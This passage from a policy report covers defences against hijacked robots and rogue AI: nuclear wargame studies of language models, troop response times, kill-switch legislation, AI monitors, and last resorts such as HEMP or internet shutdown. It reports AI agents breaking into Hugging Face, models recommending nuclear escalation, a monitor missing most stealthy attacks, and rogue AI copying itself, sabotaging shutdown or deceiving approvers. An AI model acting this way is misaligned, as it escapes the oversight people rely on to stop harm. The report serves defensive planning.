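Deadlines changed the results considerably. Against its two rivals, Claude won every game without a time limit but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a time limit and won three-quarters of those with one. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in the open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. This is worrying for a defence system, because every decision has a deadline during an attack that is killing people. But each of these win rates comes from eight games or fewer.

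The models' refusal to back down may also be partly due to the rules, since every game had a winner and a model that withdrew would lose. No people played the same games for comparison, and Payne himself says that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. An earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. It found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that small changes to the scenario affected the models' answers.

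*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of simpler tests. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In each, a model had to recommend one of several fixed options to a real country. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

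In the escalation scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. The highest rate for actual use was 1.9%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate for three models.

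The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times with the options in random order, the models gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Payne ran all of his games in English.

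Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to draft options than to launch anything. Its advice can still vary when it is asked the same question again, and staff who ask once and pass on the answer may not realise this. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but somebody would then have to decide which advice to follow while the attack continued.

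The two experiments seem to differ on how dangerous the models are, perhaps partly because Payne's models had to decide repeatedly, over an average of about 16 turns per game. A model that recommended nuclear use 1.9% of the time would have about a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 16 independent decisions. Real decisions in one crisis would not be independent, and the two experiments used different models and options. Still, a rate that looks low for one question may be unacceptable for a system that answers thousands. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice format does not reproduce how anyone uses these models or should use them.

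Neither experiment measured speed, because a turn in Payne's games has no fixed length. An average game would last about as long as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 if each turn took a day, but less than three minutes if each turn took ten seconds. President Kennedy's advisers spent 43 hours in recorded meetings during that crisis, and OpenAI's staff needed five and a half hours to begin stopping their own agents.

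## What armed forces and governments could do, and how quickly

After a government decides to act, it still has to get soldiers, equipment or commands to the machines. A halt command could reach a whole fleet of robots within minutes, but it works only if the robots respond to it. Soldiers can stop a machine that doesn't respond to commands, but they need hours to reach a city in their own country and days or weeks to arrive in large numbers on another continent.

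### How soon soldiers could arrive

Governments have designed most of their rapid-reaction units for crises abroad. The United States keeps a brigade of paratroopers, the Immediate Response Force, ready to start leaving within 18 hours of an order. NATO had a task force whose leading units could move within two or three days, and in 2022 its members agreed to replace it with a much larger pool of troops. Each American state has a small reaction force in its National Guard, the part-time force that governors can call out.

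| Force | Time from the order | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| National Guard reaction force, in each American state | 8 hours, with more to follow within 24 | About 100 soldiers, then several hundred more |
| US Immediate Response Force | 18 hours until the first troops leave | About 4,000 |
| NATO's Very High Readiness Joint Task Force, until 2024 | 2–3 days until the first troops leave | About 5,000 |
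| NATO's current first tier | Up to 10 days | Over 100,000 |
| NATO's current second tier | 10–30 days | About 200,000 |
| NATO's current third tier | 30–180 days | At least 500,000 |

These are planning targets, and most of them set the time by which a unit should be ready to leave, which can be long before it arrives and starts work. After a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad on 31 December 2019, about 750 paratroopers left for the region almost at once, but most of the brigade followed over several days.

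Forces deployed at home have shorter distances to travel, but approval can take longer than the journey. When a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the head of the Capitol Police asked the National Guard for help at 13:49. William Walker, the general commanding the capital's Guard, told the Senate that he received approval at 17:08 and that his soldiers, who were already waiting on buses, reached the building in under twenty minutes. According to the Pentagon's timeline, the acting defence secretary gave his approval at 16:32. If both accounts are right, that approval took 36 minutes to reach Walker.

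Police and firefighters would reach a robot attack first. They could close streets, get people indoors and upstairs, and block narrow places with vehicles. They would lack numbers and equipment, and soldiers could supply both. But an infantry unit with rifles and no jammers may not do much better than the police against small drones.

### What the law allows at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars federal troops from enforcing the law inside the United States. The president can override it by invoking the Insurrection Act, and it does not apply to National Guard soldiers under a governor's command. Under a rule called immediate response authority, a local commander can help save lives at the request of civilian officials without waiting for approval from Washington.

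None of this would stop a soldier from disabling a robot that is attacking someone. The legal questions concern other actions, such as searching private warehouses for more robots or forcing residents to stay indoors. Soldiers conducting such a search would be doing their ordinary job of repelling an attack if a foreign state had sent the robots, but the search might count as law enforcement if a criminal had sent them. A government would therefore not know which of its powers apply until it knew who was attacking.

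The law on drones is more restrictive. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime, and jamming its radio link is usually illegal too. Congress at first exempted only a few federal departments, and it exempted the armed forces mainly around certain bases and other listed sites. A December 2025 law began extending these exemptions to state and local police with federal training. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge an officer who shoots down a drone that is killing people, but police forces had little reason to buy jammers they could not legally use.

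Deciding whether to attack a hijacked vehicle is harder when it has passengers. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would be killing innocent people on board. Soldiers might have to decide within seconds whether to fire at a hijacked driverless car with a family inside.

### Networks that soldiers share with the attacker

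Armed forces have their own radios and satellites, but they also rely on civilian companies. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on a commercial satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Civilian contractors also carry much of the American military's equipment. A Senate investigation reported in 2014 that hackers linked to China had broken into these contractors' systems at least 20 times in a year, and that the military's transport command had known about only two of the break-ins.

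An attacker with that kind of access could delay troops without fighting them, by sending their fuel to the wrong railway yard or cancelling their flights. In the port attack that Vermeer and colleagues imagine, hijacked vehicles and locomotives block the roads and railways. Units that have practised with paper orders and couriers would keep moving, though more slowly.

### Halting a fleet through its maker

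A company can act quickly on machines it can reach remotely, but recovery can take days once it loses contact with them. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines took about five days to return to normal.

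A fleet that still obeys orders is easier to stop. On 11 September 2001, American air traffic controllers ordered all civilian aircraft in the sky, about 4,500 of them, to land, and the sky was clear in roughly two and a half hours. Almost all the pilots were free to comply because the attackers had seized only four aircraft. In a robot hijacking, the maker may no longer control the machines that most need to stop.

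Vermeer and colleagues propose several safeguards that makers could build into robots. Each robot would carry a receiver for a safe-shutdown signal. After receiving the signal, its first priority would be to avoid people, then to avoid critical infrastructure, then to go to a safe place and wait. A ground robot can stop where it is, but a drone has to find somewhere to land or crash. Other transmitters would keep robots away from places such as oil refineries, and an encrypted channel would let authorised people steer a robot out of danger. Beacons would report each robot's position and condition, which could help people detect an attack sooner. In the invented city, the dispatcher would have learned more from a map showing 3,000 delivery robots leaving their routes at 08:00 than from the first ambulance calls.

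They also suggest that robots should accept software updates only while plugged in at an authorised charging station. If each robot charges once a day, a malicious update would take up to a day to reach the whole fleet, giving engineers a chance to catch it. But an attacker could write an update that waits a week before doing anything, so that all the robots start together. The corrected software would then also take up to a day to reach the fleet, and it would not reach any robots that stopped returning to their chargers.

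The encrypted channel would make up for that delay, but it would be a tempting target for intruders, like the shutdown switches that players discussed in RAND's exercise. A limit on speed, grip or motor power built into the hardware avoids that risk because it works without a signal.

A delivery robot that cannot go faster than walking pace is less dangerous, no matter who controls it. As a general rule, RAND says a robot should have only the abilities its job requires, and makers should have to justify each extra one. Vermeer and colleagues would go further in some cases, for example by banning armed civilian robots and keeping AGI out of the software that controls mobile robots.

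These safeguards would take years to have much effect, because robots already sold would stay in use. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that almost any broad restriction has an economic cost, and that inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. A manufacturer could also follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. The researchers argue for starting now because designs and standards are still cheap to change.

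### Stopping an AI system where it runs

If the attacker is an AI system, its developer may be able to stop it. OpenAI set itself time limits for this after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity.

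That adds up to about an hour, compared with the five and a half hours OpenAI needed in July. The new system uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. It may be slower in practice, since California's lawsuit alleges a two-hour delay in September, a month after OpenAI announced the rule.

Automation could remove that human delay. OpenAI told members of Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. That claim is easier to make because the designers already know the details of the incident.

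An automatic shutdown works only if the monitor that triggers it detects the attack. Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each past the monitor ten times. According to Axios, the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight of the 40 every time. The attacks were designed to be hard to spot, and the monitor might do better against clumsy ones, but a rogue AI capable of planning a mass attack would probably hide its actions well too.

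Other switches cut off something an AI needs. Salesforce sells one that blocks an agent's login credentials, which should stop it from using the systems they unlock. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid licence. If licences had to be renewed daily, refusing renewal would stop a rogue AI's chips within a day, without anybody having to find them. This would require cooperation between the countries that have such chips, protection against forged licences, and years to replace the chips already in use.

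Outsiders could also cut a data centre's power or its network connections. Data centres have batteries and diesel generators, often with fuel for a day or more, so the computers may keep running after grid power is cut until somebody goes inside. Cutting the network cables is quicker, and it leaves the computers running for investigators to examine. Either measure works well against an AI confined to one known building. But Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, and a rogue AI could copy itself to others.

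### A legal power to order a shutdown

The American government has already blocked access to AI models at short notice. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily cut off access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A month later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create an emergency power.

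Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the largest developers would have to be able to slow, restrict or shut down their models, and that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Possible grounds for an order include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths through unintended conduct. The government could not shut down a model directly. The company would carry out the order "as soon as practicable", and officials would check afterwards.

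The robots in the invented city would have killed ten people within 50 minutes. The bill would still not have helped, because it covers AI models that escape human control, but a human intruder had taken over those robots.

The bill has gaps even for rogue AI. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is longer than OpenAI took after the first intrusion at Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were responsible. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outside users. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the case that prompted it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

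Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law to stop an intrusion immediately. He also warns, in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that companies might do the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. He is probably right about speed, since somebody has to notice the intrusion first. The more useful part of the bill is the duty to build and maintain the switches, because an order to use a switch has no effect if nobody has built one.

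### Three last resorts

Once an AI has spread across the world, its developer alone can no longer switch it off. Vermeer examined what the United States could then do on its own and at short notice. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. His paper sets out what would have to be true for each option to work.

| Option | Conditions for it to work |
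|---|---|
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) | The pulse damages enough of the electronics the AI uses; enough suitable warheads and missiles are available; the AI loses more than people do; other nuclear powers do not retaliate |
| Stopping internet routing | The government controls nearly all the largest networks, including foreign ones; they stop quickly; the AI cannot build other routes |
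| Shutting down the domain name system | The government controls all 12 organisations that run its central servers; stored copies of the records are not enough; the AI cannot manage without names |
| Disconnecting cables and exchanges | Nearly all governments agree; thousands of people act at hundreds of sites; traffic cannot take another path |
| "Digital vermin" | The programs can break into the AI's computers and adapt fast enough to survive there |
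| "Hunter-killer" AI | It can break in and defeat the rogue AI, and people keep control of it |

A HEMP would take effect fastest, because missiles could carry the warheads into position within an hour. Its first, very short pulse induces high voltages in anything that conducts electricity. At the peak field strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls cuts the field inside to about a tenth, and large data centres may be built similarly. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer concludes that nobody could know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

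A single explosion can also affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would receive more than three-quarters of the peak strength. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would need time to recover between explosions, and how much time is unknown.

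Long cables pick up the most energy, so the power grid is more exposed than a computer inside a shielded building. The attack might therefore leave hospitals, water pumps and the defenders' own computers without power while an AI with shielded robots and backup copies kept operating. To other nuclear powers, it would look like a first strike on their infrastructure, and they might fire back before anyone could explain. Vermeer thinks that if the AI's computers were in a few known places, cutting their power would do less harm than this attack.

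### Turning off the internet

A single country can sometimes disconnect itself from the internet quickly. In January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to shut down, and most of the country's networks disappeared from the global internet in about half an hour. Egypt had only a handful of important providers, and all of them were subject to the government's orders. The OECD estimated that the five-day shutdown cost at least $90 million.

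The global internet has no such point of control. Vermeer first considers the routing system, which networks use to exchange information about where to send data. If the largest networks all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of those networks are outside the United States.

He finds the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses, a more practical target. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day, because many computers keep copies of the records. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without names, so people would lose access to the internet well before the AI did.

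Cutting the physical connections would be harder for an AI to get around. More than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, and over 1,000 exchanges pass traffic between networks. A few of these carry far more than the rest, so disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchanges and certain groups of cables could stop most traffic. An AI could still communicate over the remaining private links and satellites, but more slowly.

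Whichever method a government chose, the AI would remain on the computers it already occupied, and people would have to remove it without the internet. Facebook had a similar problem on a smaller scale in October 2021, when a maintenance error disconnected its network from the internet for about six hours. Some employees could not get into the buildings to fix it because their door badges depended on the same network. A worldwide shutdown would also disconnect hospitals, banks, traffic systems and parts of the armed forces.

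### Sending an AI after an AI

Vermeer thinks defensive AI is more likely to work than the other options, although nobody has built it for this purpose. Programs he calls digital vermin would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A hunter-killer AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would have one advantage, since its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power.

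A hunter-killer AI would be hard to control. It might be too slow if it had to wait for human approval, but with enough freedom to win, it might become a second rogue AI. People could stop it with an off switch, but its opponent could use the switch too.

Self-spreading defences have gone wrong before. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers to remove another worm, Blaster, and install the missing security update. It generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including the US Navy's. A program capable of fighting an adaptive AI would be much harder to predict than Welchia, which was simple and only had to remove a worm that could not react.

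Vermeer suggests combining the options, starting with defensive AI, then restricting the internet, and using a HEMP only if everything else fails. But an internet shutdown would cut the hunter-killer AI off from its targets and controllers, and a HEMP might destroy the data centres that gave that AI its advantage. He concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most.

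### Would hardening buy time?

Vermeer is more hopeful about defences that people build in advance. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, trying to keep a message from an AI called AIvan. As AIvan's abilities grow, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals, switch to stronger encryption, and finally use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. However intelligent AIvan is, it cannot recover the message without the key. It would have to steal the key or trick somebody into handing it over, which takes time and might expose the AI.

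They expect these defences only to delay the attacker and make detection more likely. The main weakness is the people involved, whom an AI might persuade or deceive. The proposed remedy is to require several people to act together.

A robot maker could apply this to its software updates. Suppose an update needs the approval of three managers, an AI has a 10% chance of fooling each of them, and each has a 90% chance of answering the phone at night. The AI would fool all three 0.1% of the time, but the maker could reach all three for an emergency halt only 73% of the time. If any three of five managers were enough, the maker could reach enough of them 99% of the time, and the AI would fool enough of them a little under 1% of the time. These figures assume the managers' chances are independent, but a phone failure or one very convincing lie could affect all five.

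*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people have already beaten many of the proposed safeguards. For example, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached machines that had no internet connection. The reply also argues that hardening would take years, which may be too long if AI improves quickly, and that there is far too much to protect. An AI might kill 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, to frighten everyone else into submission, and it could do so using weapons, water supplies, power stations or hacked cars.

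Stuxnet is better evidence for delay than the reply suggests. Its makers, widely believed to be the American and Israeli governments, needed years of preparation and someone to carry the worm to computers that were not connected to the internet. But the worm damaged centrifuges for months before outsiders identified it, which is evidence against the hope that strong defences will expose an attacker quickly. The point about the number of targets is more serious, because an attacker needs only one unhardened target.

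The cost may be easier to justify than the reply implies. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI accidents are likely to become routine, and that countries and companies able to absorb them will gain more from AI in the long run. A hospital that can work without its network would benefit during an ordinary software failure, and a robot maker with a tested halt procedure would benefit the first time it shipped a bad update. Both therefore have reason to pay for these preparations even if they don't believe in a machine uprising.

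Another problem with planning is that attackers can read published plans. Even an AI far weaker than the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine could learn from them which engineers to impersonate, which telephone exchange to disable first, and how many deaths would trigger a response.

In the nineteenth century, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Some emergency measures meet a similar standard. An attacker gains little from knowing that a robot's motor is too weak to hurt anyone, or that staff can turn a water plant's valves by hand. A plan that depends on one control room or one telephone number does not meet this standard, so officials would need alternatives that they had agreed in person and never put on a networked computer.
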